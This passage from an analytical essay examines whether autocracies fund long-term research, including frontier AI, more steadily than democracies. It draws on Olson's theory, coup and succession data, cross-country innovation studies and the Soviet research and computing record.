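Olson conceded that democratic leaders may have shorter horizons than the typical autocrat and that democracies lose efficiency as a result. He argued for democracy because its courts and property rights outlast any leader, which is why people in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. This matters for frontier AI because most American investment in it is private, and a company planning a data centre needs confidence in its contracts more than a president who plans for the long term.

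Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions the premise that a stationary bandit acts like a profit-maximiser, citing Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson himself noted that autocrats spend heavily on military power, prestige and territory. Those tastes could lead an autocrat to fund an AI programme, but the funding would depend on the ruler's ambitions rather than the programme's expected economic return.

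### Coups, old age and succession

The length of an autocrat's time horizon can be partly estimated from data on coups. Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, calculated how often autocrats faced coup attempts between 1948 and 1982. The rate was 32% in the first year of rule, 20% in the second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. Their explanation is that officers obey an autocrat when they expect other officers to obey him, and each year in power strengthens that expectation.

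Clague et al. (1996) found that property and contract rights were more secure under longer-ruling autocrats and in older democracies. These rights could be less secure in new democracies than in established autocracies. This supports Olson's view that rulers with longer time horizons have more reason to protect property, and it undermines any simple comparison of regime types. Later findings are mixed. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) cite one study linking an autocrat's long tenure to better institutions and another linking low government turnover to less secure property rights.

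Long-serving autocrats grow old, but Clague and colleagues thought this mattered less than it seems, because even an 80-year-old American man could expect to live more than five more years. Five years is long enough to make looting some assets unattractive, but too short to see the results of a fifteen-year technology programme. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's *No Country for Old Men* (2022) models a dictator who spreads the economy's resources over his expected reign, and predicts that growth falls when his risk of death or overthrow rises. Data on dictators from 116 countries support this prediction, even after allowing for fixed differences between countries, years and individual dictators.

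Succession is harder for an autocracy to solve. Olson argued that any body strong enough to install the next ruler would be strong enough to remove the present one, so an absolute ruler won't tolerate it. Hereditary rule avoids this problem by making the heir obvious, and a king who cares about his heir has a longer horizon. But *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* cites a large sample in which only 6.4% of leaders were hereditary. A ruling party could instead have firm rules for replacing leaders. By Olson's logic, though, each leader has a motive to weaken those rules, so the party's horizon is only as secure as its power over its leader.

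The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that when a leader died in office, economic growth changed in autocracies but not in democracies, and that the effect was larger where the leader had faced few constraints. A patient autocrat's programme may therefore end when he dies, which counts against the claim that autocracies invest steadily, even if he never cuts the programme's budget.

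### A programme that takes ten years

In the coalition example, a programme cost 20 and was worth 0.5 to every citizen. Each member of a coalition of 200 would give up 0.1 in cash for it, while each member of a coalition of five would give up 4. Now suppose the 0.5 arrives after ten years. The leader's backers discount each year by a factor of 0.95, and they count the benefit only if the leader is still in office. If her chance of surviving each year is 0.90, the programme is worth

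0.5 × (0.95 × 0.90)^10 ≈ 0.10

to each of them. With a yearly chance of 0.97, it is worth about 0.22.

| Yearly chance of staying in office | Chance of lasting ten years | Value to each backer | Coalition size above which backers prefer the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Not needed | 0.50 | 40 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.30 | 67 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 0.22 | 91 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.10 | 192 |

The coalition of five rejects the programme in every row. Even a ruler who is certain to stay in power can offer her backers only 0.30 in place of 4, so a longer horizon would not close the gap. The coalition of 200 accepts the programme comfortably at 0.97 and only just at 0.90, but would take the cash at 0.89. The autocratic advantage claim is therefore right that delay can make a democracy drop research it would otherwise fund, but it doesn't follow that an autocracy would fund that research instead.

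The calculation assumes that the programme is certain to work, that the whole cost is paid now, and that the leader's chance of survival is the same every year, whatever she funds. Its most doubtful assumption is that backers get nothing if the leader loses power. Supporters of a defeated party still benefit from open research, so the value of that research to them is closer to 0.30 whoever governs. Insiders whose contracts depend on the ruler have more reason to worry about his survival.

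Delay also affects whether insiders support other kinds of AI spending. In the earlier example, they accepted a research programme if 17.5 of the 20 came back to their firms as profit. With a ten-year wait and a 0.97 chance of survival, they would want about 18.9, leaving 1.1 for research. A military programme worth 5 to each insider is worth 3 if the war is ten years away, even if the regime is certain to last until then. That is less than the 4 in cash, so a small coalition would fund weapons only against a nearer or graver threat. A surveillance system keeps its full value because it works as soon as the police install it.

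### When a longer horizon makes matters worse

Olson's argument implies that security makes autocrats better investors. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, argues that it can do the opposite, because roads, schools and other public investments make it easier for people outside the ruling group to organise against it. In his model a ruling group receives a share s of national income and chooses its public investment, g, so that

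s × (extra output from the last unit) = 1 + δ × (extra risk of losing power) × (value of keeping power)

A more patient group has a higher discount factor δ, which increases the last term because the group cares more about still being in power in the future.

Robinson's argument can be combined with Olson's example of an autocrat who receives a third of national income and so needs a return of 3 on each unit invested. If that unit also raises his chance of losing power by one percentage point, and power is worth 100 to him in present terms, he expects to lose a further 1 and needs a return of 6. The equation has the same form as Bonfiglioli and Gancia's, in which an elected politician avoids investment because it makes her look worse now. Robinson's autocrat avoids it because it would later strengthen his rivals.

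In the basic version of Robinson's model, public investment lasts for only one period, so patience adds no incentive to invest. When investment can accumulate, patience also makes its future output more valuable, and the model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Robinson uses cases to show that the danger is real. Rafael Trujillo came to control about 85% of the Dominican economy, and three members of the Somoza family ruled Nicaragua from 1937 to 1979. Both had a large stake in their country's income, and the Somozas had a dynasty to plan for, yet Nicaraguan income per person grew by only 0.8% a year under them. He found no sign that the leaders behind growth in South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan had dynastic ambitions. That is debatable, since Chiang Kai-shek's son later ruled Taiwan and Lee Kuan Yew's son became prime minister of Singapore.

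A long reign doesn't prove that a ruler expected one. As Robinson acknowledges, the Somozas might have feared overthrow every year and survived by luck, although he thinks the historical record shows that they felt secure. The same problem affects any study that uses years in power to measure time horizons.

How far his argument applies to AI depends on the kind of investment. Universities train people who may organise against the regime, whereas a state-controlled data centre is less of a threat and may help the ruler contain opposition.

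### Can outcomes reveal a ruler's priorities?

Because no one can observe a ruler's time horizon directly, the economists Emanuele Millemaci, Fabio Monteforte and Jonathan Temple tried to infer it from results. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* covers more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019, using ten-year averages. It examines the "autocratic gamble", economists' term for the tendency of growth rates to vary more among autocracies than among democracies. Income per person in stable autocracies grew by an average of 1.4% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across countries and decades. Stable democracies averaged 2.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

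One explanation is that some autocrats are far-sighted and benevolent while others are thieves. Another is that all of them are self-interested, but growth happens to serve some of them. If the first explanation is right, the best autocracies should also stand out in schooling, health and the quality of decisions.

To test this, the three economists built an index of "long-term benevolence" from six V-Dem indicators. Three measure whether leaders give reasons, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments in public debate before important policy changes. The others measure whether government spending goes to public goods or favoured groups, and how equally people get basic education and health care. The economists combined the six using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted score capturing the most shared variation. The indicators have roughly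 equal weights, and the score accounts for about two-thirds of their total variation.

Democracies scored higher, and after controls for geography, religion, legal origins and other background factors, the gap was more than 0.85 standard deviations in every decade and more than one in the first four. When an automated method chose the controls, the gap fell to 0.74 in the 1990s and 0.81 in the 2000s, still large. Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scorers of the 2010s.

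Something else could cause both democracy and good government, so the study used instruments, which are factors that influence whether a country is democratic but should not otherwise affect the outcome. One was the share of farmland suited to irrigation, which is associated with autocracy today. The other was historical exposure to the Western and Eastern Churches, on the theory that the medieval Catholic Church's marriage rules broke up strong kin networks and so helped participatory government develop. The estimated benefit of democracy was usually larger with these instruments.

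This is weak support for a causal claim, and the economists themselves advise caution. Irrigation potential predicted democracy poorly, and both instruments weakened with more controls. Church history could also have affected schools and hospitals directly, which would violate the method's main assumption.

The finding that democracies are at least as likely as autocracies to exceed any given score doesn't depend on the instruments. It held without the high-income countries, and for closed and electoral autocracies separately. Autocracies varied more than democracies on some of the six indicators, particularly respect for counterarguments, where the ratio of standard deviations was close to the one for growth. But they varied slightly less on education and health. No group of autocracies had exceptional results to match the growth miracles, so the economists conclude that those miracles probably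 came from regimes' self-interest.

In data on 85 countries, a one-unit rise in the index was followed by an increase in public investment of about 0.55% of GDP over the next five years, after controlling for earlier investment and fixed differences between countries. A second statistical method gave a less certain result that was sensitive to technical choices. Public investment here means all government capital spending, from roads to prisons, so these results are weak evidence about investment in research.

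One objection is that respect for counterarguments is close to being part of democracy. When the economists rebuilt the index from only the education, health and public-goods indicators, most of the findings held, but the index no longer predicted public investment. The link with investment therefore depends on the indicators that are hardest to separate from democracy.

Outcomes also reflect what a government is able to do. Two rulers with the same priorities will get different scores if one has trained teachers and an honest civil service and the other has neither. The investment test reduces this problem by comparing changes within a country, but the problem remains in the comparison of autocracies with democracies.

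The index is least informative about a ruler who is patient without being benevolent. A 2023 draft of *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* used the same six indicators but called the result "long-term orientation", and stated that the data couldn't distinguish this from benevolence. The new name is more accurate, because an autocrat who neglected rural schools and clinics for thirty years to build chip factories and missiles would get a low score despite his long horizon. The study is good evidence against the claim that autocrats are benevolent, but the argument for an autocratic advantage requires only that they be patient.

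## Cross-country statistics on research spending and innovation

Some cross-country studies measure research directly, whereas those of schools, health and public investment provide little evidence about it. Some of these research studies compare inputs, mainly money, and others compare outputs, mainly patents and academic papers. Input studies are relevant to the claim that autocracies spend more, and output studies, at least those that hold spending constant, are relevant to the claim that autocracies get better results.

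### Who spends more

Business-funded and government-funded research, each as a share of GDP, both rose with democracy scores in a comparison of 34 countries by Commander, Estrin and De Silva for the LSE Business Review. They used OECD data on research spending in 2019 and the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. There were large exceptions. The Russian government spent far more on research than the country's score would predict, and Chinese companies spent nearly as large a share of GDP as American ones. The comparison relies on simple plots that don't adjust for differences in wealth, which could explain the whole pattern.

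By contrast, Tran (2022), in *Democracy and corporate R&D investment*, used 114,318 company observations from 34 countries between 2002 and 2016 and found that democracy was associated with lower corporate research spending. This is the most direct statistical support for the claim that autocracies spend more. But all the companies in a country share the same democracy score in a given year, and the score changes slowly, so for a question about regimes the sample is closer to 34 cases than to 114,318.

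Tran's result is also compatible with the plots. Suppose a democracy has 100 companies that each spend 4 million on research, and an autocracy of the same size has 20 that each spend 6 million. The average company spends more in the autocracy, but total company spending is 400 million in the democracy and only 120 million in the autocracy. A regime that discourages people from founding research companies could look good in company data because companies that were never founded don't appear in it.

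### Comparing countries with themselves

The obvious way to deal with wealth and other lasting differences is to follow countries that change regime. This invented table gives research spending as a percentage of GDP in four countries:

| Country | Earlier decade | Later decade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Democracy, 2.6 | Democracy, 2.8 | +0.2 |
| B | Democracy, 2.0 | Democracy, 2.2 | +0.2 |
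| C | Autocracy, 0.2 | Autocracy, 0.4 | +0.2 |
| D | Autocracy, 1.2 | Democracy, 1.4 | +0.2 |

The five democratic entries average 2.2 and the three autocratic ones average 0.6, so the raw correlation between democracy and research spending is strongly positive. But only country D changed regime, and its spending rose by 0.2 points, the same as in every other country, so the estimated effect of democratisation is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The raw gap of 1.6 points comes from other ways in which A and B differ from C and D.

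Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. With many countries and years, they usually estimate it with a regression of the form

research = β × democracy + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect absorbs everything about a country that stays the same, and the year effect absorbs whatever happens to all countries at once. The estimate of β, the effect of democracy, therefore comes from countries like D. This method removes a lot of bias but also discards most of the data. If few countries change regime, or if research takes decades to respond, an estimate near zero may mean only that the data were too limited to show an effect.

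Filippetti and Vezzani (2020), in *The political economy of public research*, applied this method to government-funded research in 41 countries between 1981 and 2017 to find out which political institutions favour it. In their fullest model, proportional elections were associated with an extra 0.04% of GDP in funding, a second legislative chamber with an extra 0.22%, and broad civil society organisations with an extra 0.06%. Legal limits on public spending were associated with 0.06% less. Constitutions rarely change, so the large estimate for a second chamber must rest on a handful of countries. The result for elections isn't settled either, since in other estimates for OECD countries, majoritarian governments budget more for research.

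The study is often relevant to arguments about democracy but provides little evidence about autocracy. A check that excluded the least democratic countries removed only four (China, Russia, Singapore and Turkey) and hardly changed the results. The variable closest to regime type is a 0-to-1 index of how well the legislature and other bodies can oversee the executive. Its coefficient was −0.052, with a standard error of the same size, so going from no oversight to full oversight could plausibly change government research spending by anything from −0.15% to +0.05% of GDP. The study therefore found no clear effect, but few countries in its sample had weak oversight.

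Blum (2020) tracked defence budgets in 110 countries from 1972 to 2013 and found that democratisation cut them by about 10% in ordinary regressions and about 20% in instrumental-variable regressions. Some military research is funded from these budgets, so autocracies could have an advantage in weapons technology but not in research generally. This fits the coalition example, in which a small coalition turned down open research but funded weapons against a serious threat.

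### Popper's hypothesis

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known reasons to expect more innovation from democracies. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) summarises his argument that central planning is inefficient and stifles individual initiative, and that censorship stops people from criticising bad ideas and exchanging good ones. "Popper's hypothesis" is economists' name for the prediction that open societies innovate more. The paper also gives the opposing view, that top-down coordination explains the rapid technological catch-up of China and Vietnam.

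Large statistical studies disagree on whether democracy increases innovation. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) found no direct positive effect. *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues) later found one using different methods and data. *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?* (Seo and Lee, 2024) criticised both studies and also found a positive effect. *Democracy’s limited impact on innovation* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found no such effect among developing countries.

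| Study | Countries and years | Measure of innovation | Method | Effect of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156, 1964–2010 | Patent counts, citations and originality | Difference-in-differences | None found |
| Wang and colleagues | 132, 1980–2017 | Patent and trademark applications | GMM, which uses past values to reduce reverse causation | Positive |
| Seo and Lee | 101, 1997–2018 | Patents granted in the United States | Poisson regression, a method for counts | Positive, but size depends on the index |
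| Ahmed and colleagues | 61 developing, 2013–2020 | Innovation Output Index | Ordinary, fixed-effects and GMM regressions | None found |

Gao and colleagues accept that democracies innovate more than autocracies, but they did not find that becoming a democracy caused an increase in innovation. The invented table shows the same pattern.

Seo and Lee's results show the pattern in real data. Their Poisson regressions control for income per person, population, trade and research intensity. Without country effects, their binary measure of democracy had a coefficient of 0.388, which means that democracies had about 47% more patents than similar autocracies (e^0.388 ≈ 1.47). With country effects, which account for lasting differences between countries, the coefficient fell to 0.059, or about 6%, so most of the gap came from those differences.

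However, when Seo and Lee used the Polity score, the coefficient barely fell, from 0.028 to 0.025 per point. A ten-point rise in Polity would then increase patents by about 28%. The two-way measure changes only when a country crosses the line between autocracy and democracy, while the Polity score also changes with smaller movements on either side. Readers could take the study as evidence of a trivial or a substantial effect, depending on which index they trust.

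The precision of these estimates is also doubtful. Adding country effects reduced the standard error for the two-way measure from 0.108 to 0.006, even though the estimate then drew on much less variation. Patent counts usually vary far more than a Poisson model assumes, and a standard error that doesn't allow for this is too small.

Seo and Lee object that Gao and colleagues used methods unsuited to count data. They also object that Wang and colleagues counted patent applications filed in each country, which include those from foreigners, who may only want to protect their sales there. This makes countries with large markets look more inventive than they are. National patent offices also apply different standards, so Seo and Lee prefer American patents, for which all applicants are judged by the same standards.

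The null result from Ahmed and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. Few countries change much politically in eight years, and the researchers note that democratic transition and consolidation typically take more than two decades. Their measure of innovation, which is part of the Global Innovation Index, counts creative goods and online creativity as well as technology. The study is a reason to doubt that democratisation quickly makes a poor country more innovative, but it provides little evidence about the long run or about rich countries.

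### Academic research and the flow of information

Patents miss most basic science, so Yang and Liu (2020), in *The politics of academic innovation*, compared academic publications from 92 countries. More democratic countries published more, and their papers were cited more often. Yang and Liu suggest that academic freedom is a crucial cause, but other differences between the countries could also explain the result. The sample includes China, Russia and Singapore but not Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam.

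Tayebi (2021), in *How Does Democratization Affect the Production of Knowledge?*, followed 129 countries over time, which is a better test than comparing countries at a single point. After democratisation, citations per paper rose in social science and business, with no clear effect in other fields or on patents. Instruments based on democratic transitions in neighbouring countries gave similar results. The estimates rest on 38 democratisations and 29 reversals, so they could miss a modest effect. Tayebi argues that authoritarian governments have more reason to suppress social science because its findings may cast doubt on their competence. An autocracy has no such reason to suppress work on better training methods for AI models, and computer science is one of the fields where Tayebi found no clear benefit from democracy.

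Academic freedom may matter more than elections. *Academic Freedom and Innovation* (2023) found that countries with more academic freedom filed more patent applications, in regressions with country and year effects. The study covered 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024). To argue that academic freedom caused the increase, the researchers used earlier levels of democracy as an instrument for it, which is valid only if democracy affects innovation solely through academic freedom. The later version, *Academic freedom and innovation*, says that the dispute between Gao's and Wang's teams leaves this assumption in doubt.

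Yoon and colleagues used 1,278 yearly observations from 121 countries to compare two ways democracy might promote innovation, through pro-market institutions, such as secure property rights and stable money, and through the free flow of information. They found that democracy worked mainly through information. Pro-market institutions don't always come with free information. Singapore, for example, has one of the most market-friendly economies in the world but still practices censorship.

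If this is right, an autocracy could get some of the benefit by letting its scientists read, publish and argue freely while censoring everyone else. An average over 121 countries can't show whether a government could maintain that division for decades. The method also can't rule out that some other feature of a country produces both free information and innovation.

Newer work gives innovation a smaller role in democracy's economic effects. *Safeguarding Economic Growth Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2025) compares innovation and institutional quality as routes from democracy to growth across 123 countries and concludes that institutional quality is more important.

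### Turning finance into patents

Private investors pay for most American frontier AI, so it would be useful to know whether capital markets produce more technology under democracy. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Financial deepening and innovation*, examined this in 74 countries between 1970 and 2010, using patents granted in the United States. Democracy by itself had only a weak positive effect. Its main contribution was to make finance more productive. They estimated that

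effect of bank credit on patents = −0.502 + 0.226 × Polity score

where the effect is on the logarithm of patents and bank credit is a share of GDP. The effect turns positive at a Polity score of about 2.2. By their calculation, a rise in bank credit from 22% to 74% of GDP increases patents by 44% in a country that scores 6 and by 91% in one that scores 10. For stock markets, the turning point was lower, at about −0.4.

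A plausible reason is that governments that face constraints own less of the banking system and are less able to keep new lenders out, and competing banks abandon bad projects sooner. But the formula implies that in a country scoring −5, the same growth in credit would cut patents by more than half. Ho and colleagues call this negative effect unexpected and suggest that formal banks may displace informal lenders, who are better at serving small private companies.

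The turning point is imprecise. Its standard error is about 3, so it could plausibly be anywhere between −4 and 8. When the model uses stock-market flotations instead of bank credit, the turning point is 10.3, above the top of the Polity scale, which would mean that flotations don't help innovation even in the most democratic countries. Ho and colleagues also used 162 instruments for 74 countries. With so many instruments, the standard test for invalid ones almost never detects a problem, so its p-value of 1.000 doesn't show that they are valid.

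The study bears on which kinds of spending to compare. An autocracy could match a democracy's total investment but get less technology from it if state banks direct the money badly. Tables of research budgets would not show this democratic advantage in results.

### Why the estimates may be wrong

Income is the hardest factor to control for, because it may be both a cause of the difference between regimes and a consequence of democracy. *Effects of the institutional change based on democratization on origin and diffusion* (2020) found a strong association between democracy and GDP per person in data from the 1990s. Most regressions control for income because of this association. But Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, estimate that democratisation raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run. If a country always spends 2% of GDP on research, its research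 spending per person would also rise by 20%, but a regression that controls for income would show no effect. The larger budget still matters in a race between states, even if the share of GDP spent on research hasn't changed.

State capacity may be the real cause of what looks like an effect of democracy. Country effects remove this problem only if capacity stays constant, but many countries build better institutions while they democratise. Ho and colleagues added measures of corruption and of law and order to their model, and their result about finance mostly held. Few of the other studies can separate state capacity from democracy so directly.

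Many autocracies are missing from the data. Seo and Lee had figures on research spending for only 1,958 of 5,082 country-years, or 39%, and OECD data include hardly any autocracies. The ones that do appear, such as China, Russia and Singapore, have substantial research systems and statistical offices that report on them. Autocracies that neglect research are unlikely to publish detailed figures on it, so the available data probably make autocracies look better than they are.

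Autocracies also tend to over-report growth in the figures they do publish, as Knutsen has noted. The country effect absorbs a constant percentage overstatement of GDP, but over-reported growth makes the overstatement larger each year, which distorts comparisons over time. If true growth is 3% a year and a government reports 4%, after ten years it overstates GDP by about 10%, and a true research share of 2.0% looks like 1.8%. If the country then democratises and corrects its accounts, the measured share rises to 2.0%, and this rise appears in the regression as an effect of democracy even though the true share hasn't changed.

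Inflated research figures would bias the result the other way. If a ministry sets a target for research spending, companies and local governments have a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as research. Cross-country evidence on such relabelling is scarce, so nobody can say which error is larger.

Patents granted in the United States avoid both errors, because a foreign government can't award them to itself. But they are biased in another way, because a company that sells nothing in the United States has little reason to patent its inventions there. Ho and colleagues tried to correct for this by controlling for each country's exports to the United States. No correction can account for secret military research, because inventors don't patent it in a rival's country.

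Slow effects are a problem for every study that follows countries over time. Universities train researchers over decades, and a new democracy inherits whatever its predecessor built. Seo and Lee cite an analysis of Latin America by Waguespack, Birnir and Schroeder in which longer-lasting political systems, democratic or not, had more patent applications. The pattern was strongest in long-lasting democracies. If durability is what matters, a regression that tests for a change soon after a transition will show little effect, and may even show harm from the disruption.

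The relationship between regime type and research also need not be linear. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) argue that most evidence on democracy and income classifies countries only as democracies or autocracies, and they report economic costs for hybrid regimes, which mix features of both. They studied income rather than research, but if research follows a similar pattern, it could decline before it improves when a country moves from firm autocracy to weak democracy. The average effect across all transitions could then be near zero even if regime type matters a great deal.

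### The missing evidence on steadiness

These studies test only part of the autocratic advantage claim. They provide the most evidence on results, where democracies have either an advantage or no measurable disadvantage. On the level of spending, Tran's company data point to higher spending in autocracies, the plots of national data point to higher spending in democracies, and the studies that follow countries over time contain too few autocracies to settle the question. The studies provide little evidence on the direction of research. Filippetti and Vezzani cite figures showing that the public share of research funding in most OECD countries fell from an average of 44.2% in 1981 to 28.3% in 2014, but funding data don't show whether states steer the research that companies pay for.

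There is hardly any evidence on whether regime type predicts steady spending, the part of the claim that matters most for a long technological effort. Regressions on the level of spending can't test this, because a budget that alternates between 80 and 120 has the same average as one that stays at 100. The alternating budget would repeatedly force laboratories to dismiss people and hire them again.

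Baccini and Urpelainen (2012), in *Legislative fractionalization and partisan shifts to the left increase the volatility*, come closest to a direct test. They studied public spending on energy technology research from 1981 to 2007 in member states of the International Energy Agency, nearly all of them democracies. Spending was more volatile where many parties divided the legislature and after power shifted to the left, but not after it shifted to the right. This supports one step in the argument for an autocratic advantage, that party politics makes funding for long-term research less stable. There is no comparable estimate for autocracies, whose budgets may fluctuate for other reasons, such as a purge or a fall in the oil price.

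Pellens, Peters and colleagues (2018) found that public research spending in 26 OECD countries between 1995 and 2015 tended to rise and fall with the economy, although countries differed. So democracies cut research spending when money is short. If autocracies do the same, their research budgets should be less steady because their economies are more volatile.

Work on public budgets gives reasons to expect authoritarian spending to change either more smoothly or more erratically than democratic spending. In *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*, Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues start from the finding that democratic budgets mostly change a little each year and occasionally change a lot. An authoritarian government faces fewer institutional barriers, so it could adjust more smoothly. But it also has less incentive to gather information from civil society, so it could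 ignore a problem for years and then overreact. The researchers compared Brazil, Turkey, Malta and Russia before and after changes of regime. Whatever the results, a comparison of four countries' general budgets couldn't settle the question for research spending.

Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015) found large differences in budget stability even among 26 OECD countries, and called for more data from non-democratic regimes as the most fruitful next step. A proper test of how steady research funding is would need consistent, inflation-adjusted yearly research budgets from dozens of autocracies over several decades, but most of these governments have never published them.

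## The Soviet record: large budgets, uneven results and collapse

The Soviet Union comes closest to a long-run test of the steadiness claim. The Communist Party ruled it for about seventy years without having to win a free election, and its leaders treated science as a source of military and economic power. They also published research statistics, which few autocracies did, though the figures need careful interpretation.

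### The size of the effort

The staff figures below come from *Russian Applied Research and Development* (Gokhberg, Peck and Gács, 1997) and *Research and Development Management in the Transition to a Market Economy* (Glaziev and Schneider, 1993), two collections in which Russian statisticians reworked the old official numbers.

| Year | Staff | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 35,000 | Everyone in the official "science and scientific services" sector |
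| 1940 | 362,000 | Same |
| 1950 | 714,000 | Same |
| 1989 | 4.2 million | Same |
| 1989 | 2.1 million | Only people engaged in research and development |
| 1990 | 2.8 million | All research and development personnel |

The official sector grew by about 14% a year between 1922 and 1940, 7% a year in the 1940s despite the war, and a little under 5% a year from 1950 to 1989. According to Gokhberg and colleagues, spending, not adjusted for inflation, grew by 10.4% a year in the early 1970s, 6.4% a year over the next decade and 13.9% a year in the late 1980s. Research's share of the state budget stayed fairly stable, between 3.4% and 4.8% from 1970 to 1990.

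This looks like the steady growth that the autocratic advantage claim predicts, but the staff numbers cover only four dates and could miss a bad year between them. The spending figures are in current prices, which can hide a cut in real terms.

The Soviet research effort was huge in absolute terms but didn't take an unusual share of the economy. Russia spent about 2.0% of its GDP on research in 1990, compared with roughly 2.6% in the United States. Russia did 75% of all Soviet research but produced a smaller share of Soviet output, so the Soviet Union as a whole probably spent a lower percentage than Russia did. By 1990 the Soviet Union also had fewer research specialists relative to its workforce, with 128 for every 10,000 employed people compared with 152 in the United States. Glaziev and Schneider include estimates that the Soviet Union had more specialists than the United States in the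 early 1980s, the same number by the middle of the decade, and fewer by its end.

Older sources give much higher Soviet figures, partly because official statistics counted all university teachers as scientists, whether or not they did research, along with administrators who held a degree. The statistics did this even though they left out many engineers who did research inside factories. On this basis the government could report that a quarter of the world's scientists worked in the Soviet Union. Its statisticians also usually measured research spending as a share of a version of national income that excluded most services, which made the share look larger.

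Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. Gokhberg and colleagues put military work at about half of the research effort in the post-war decades and some 40% of spending in 1990. In *Research and Development in Russia*, a report for the US Congress, Boesman (1998) writes that defence ministries funded three-quarters of Russian research before 1991. Both accounts could be right, because defence institutes also did basic physics and computer science. American intelligence agencies made their own estimates from outside.

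A Soviet laboratory's budget is also a poor measure of what it could do. The National Intelligence Council's *Unclassified Version of NIE on "The Future of Soviet Science"* (1985), based largely on interviews with nearly 100 American scientists, concluded that money was not the main difficulty in starting a project. A laboratory had to get people and equipment into the state plan, and without them its budget bought very little. One American who chaired a conference in the Soviet Union learned that the host institute couldn't print the proceedings because its paper allotment under the five-year plan was too small.

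### How the system allocated money

In the 1970s about 70 ministries and similar agencies ran the Soviet economy, and each industrial ministry had its own research institutes. The Academy of Sciences, a separate and prestigious body, did most of the basic research, while universities mainly taught. A new product had to pass from a research institute to a design bureau, then to an experimental plant for a trial run, and finally to a factory. Factories' own laboratories did only about 8% of the country's research by 1990.

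Factory managers had little reason to want what the institutes produced. Planners judged managers by how much they produced and guaranteed that almost all of it would sell. Prices depended partly on costs, so a manager gained little from a cheaper process. Soviet engineers, for example, were among the leaders in developing continuous steel casting. But in 1990 Russian mills used it for 30% of their steel, while mills in the United States, Japan and Germany used it for 75 to 90%.

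An institute's annual funding depended on its size. Its director therefore lost funding by closing an obsolete programme, and usually opened a new laboratory for each new project. The average institution had 418 staff by the early 1990s, and some in the atomic and defence industries had thousands.

This arrangement made funding steady, which helped some scientists. The National Intelligence Council found that Soviet researchers could keep an unfashionable project going for many years more easily than Americans could, if their director supported it. But permanent funding preserved bad programmes as reliably as good ones, and a director, who could hold his post for life, could also stop work he disliked. The geologist Vladimir Belousov suppressed research on plate tectonics, the correct theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates.

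Results got worse while spending grew. The number of prototypes of new machines fell by 7.4% in the late 1970s and 6.2% in the early 1980s, each compared with the previous five years. It fell by 26.4% in 1986–89, but that period was a year shorter, which may account for much of the drop. Gokhberg and colleagues estimate that the share of Soviet products that were better than anything comparable abroad fell from 9.1% in 1980 to 4.5% in 1989.

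About three-quarters of Soviet research was in engineering, compared with at most half in the United States, and only 5% of that was basic research. Medicine and the life sciences received about 3% of spending, compared with roughly 10% in the United States. These proportions reflected the leadership's priorities of heavy industry and weapons.

### Where priority held: bombs and rockets

The defence sector had first claim on scarce resources. Its roughly 700 research institutions received imported instruments, foreign currency and new buildings, and their staff had high salaries and better housing, food and medical care than most citizens. The state also built about 60 closed towns for defence and nuclear research, with a total population of more than 3 million.

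The Soviet Union's highest-priority programmes succeeded. It tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961. These successes are the best evidence that an autocrat can concentrate resources on a distant technical goal, since the country was much poorer than its rival and had recently lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War. They also fit the earlier coalition example, in which even a small coalition paid for weapons.

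Boesman quotes the historian Harley Balzer, who attributed the quality of Soviet military technology to higher standards and "a massive inspection system". Inspectors could reject bad components and make the factory try again, but this was enormously expensive, and no civilian customer could have paid for it. The method worked for a few programmes because all other customers took what was left.

Even top-priority Soviet projects did not always last. The N1 rocket was meant to carry cosmonauts to the Moon as the Soviet Union tried to catch up with Apollo. All four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972 failed, and the leadership then abandoned it.

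### Computing: from early success to System/360

Sergei Lebedev's group near Kiev had a working electronic computer by 1951, and *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a history of Western export controls and Soviet technology policy, judges that Soviet computing was a real challenge to the West in the late 1950s. But by the mid-1960s several Soviet institutes were producing separate lines of machines, and a program written for one generally wouldn't run on another. IBM, by contrast, had announced System/360 in 1964, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same software.

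The planners responded in 1966 by calling for a Soviet family of compatible machines, known as Ryad ("row" or "series"). The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* describes what followed from the viewpoint of V. K. Levin, an engineer central to the project. Lebedev's institute got the job but doubted the value of compatibility and did little. Other designers were busy getting their existing machines into production. Potential customers talked a lot about the usefulness of computers, Levin recalls, but hardly any could name a problem that urgently needed one.

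In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn decided that Soviet engineers should copy a foreign design exactly so that they could use its software. The following month, officials offered to let Levin lead the pilot project on condition that he finish within six months. His team based the design on System/360 and delivered seven volumes of plans that summer.

*How IBM Won*, an archival study (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025), shows that Soviet leaders accepted in 1967 that earlier attempts to speed up computer production had failed and that the gap with advanced countries was still growing. The archival files included letters from scientists and reports from Soviet embassies in the United States, Japan and France.

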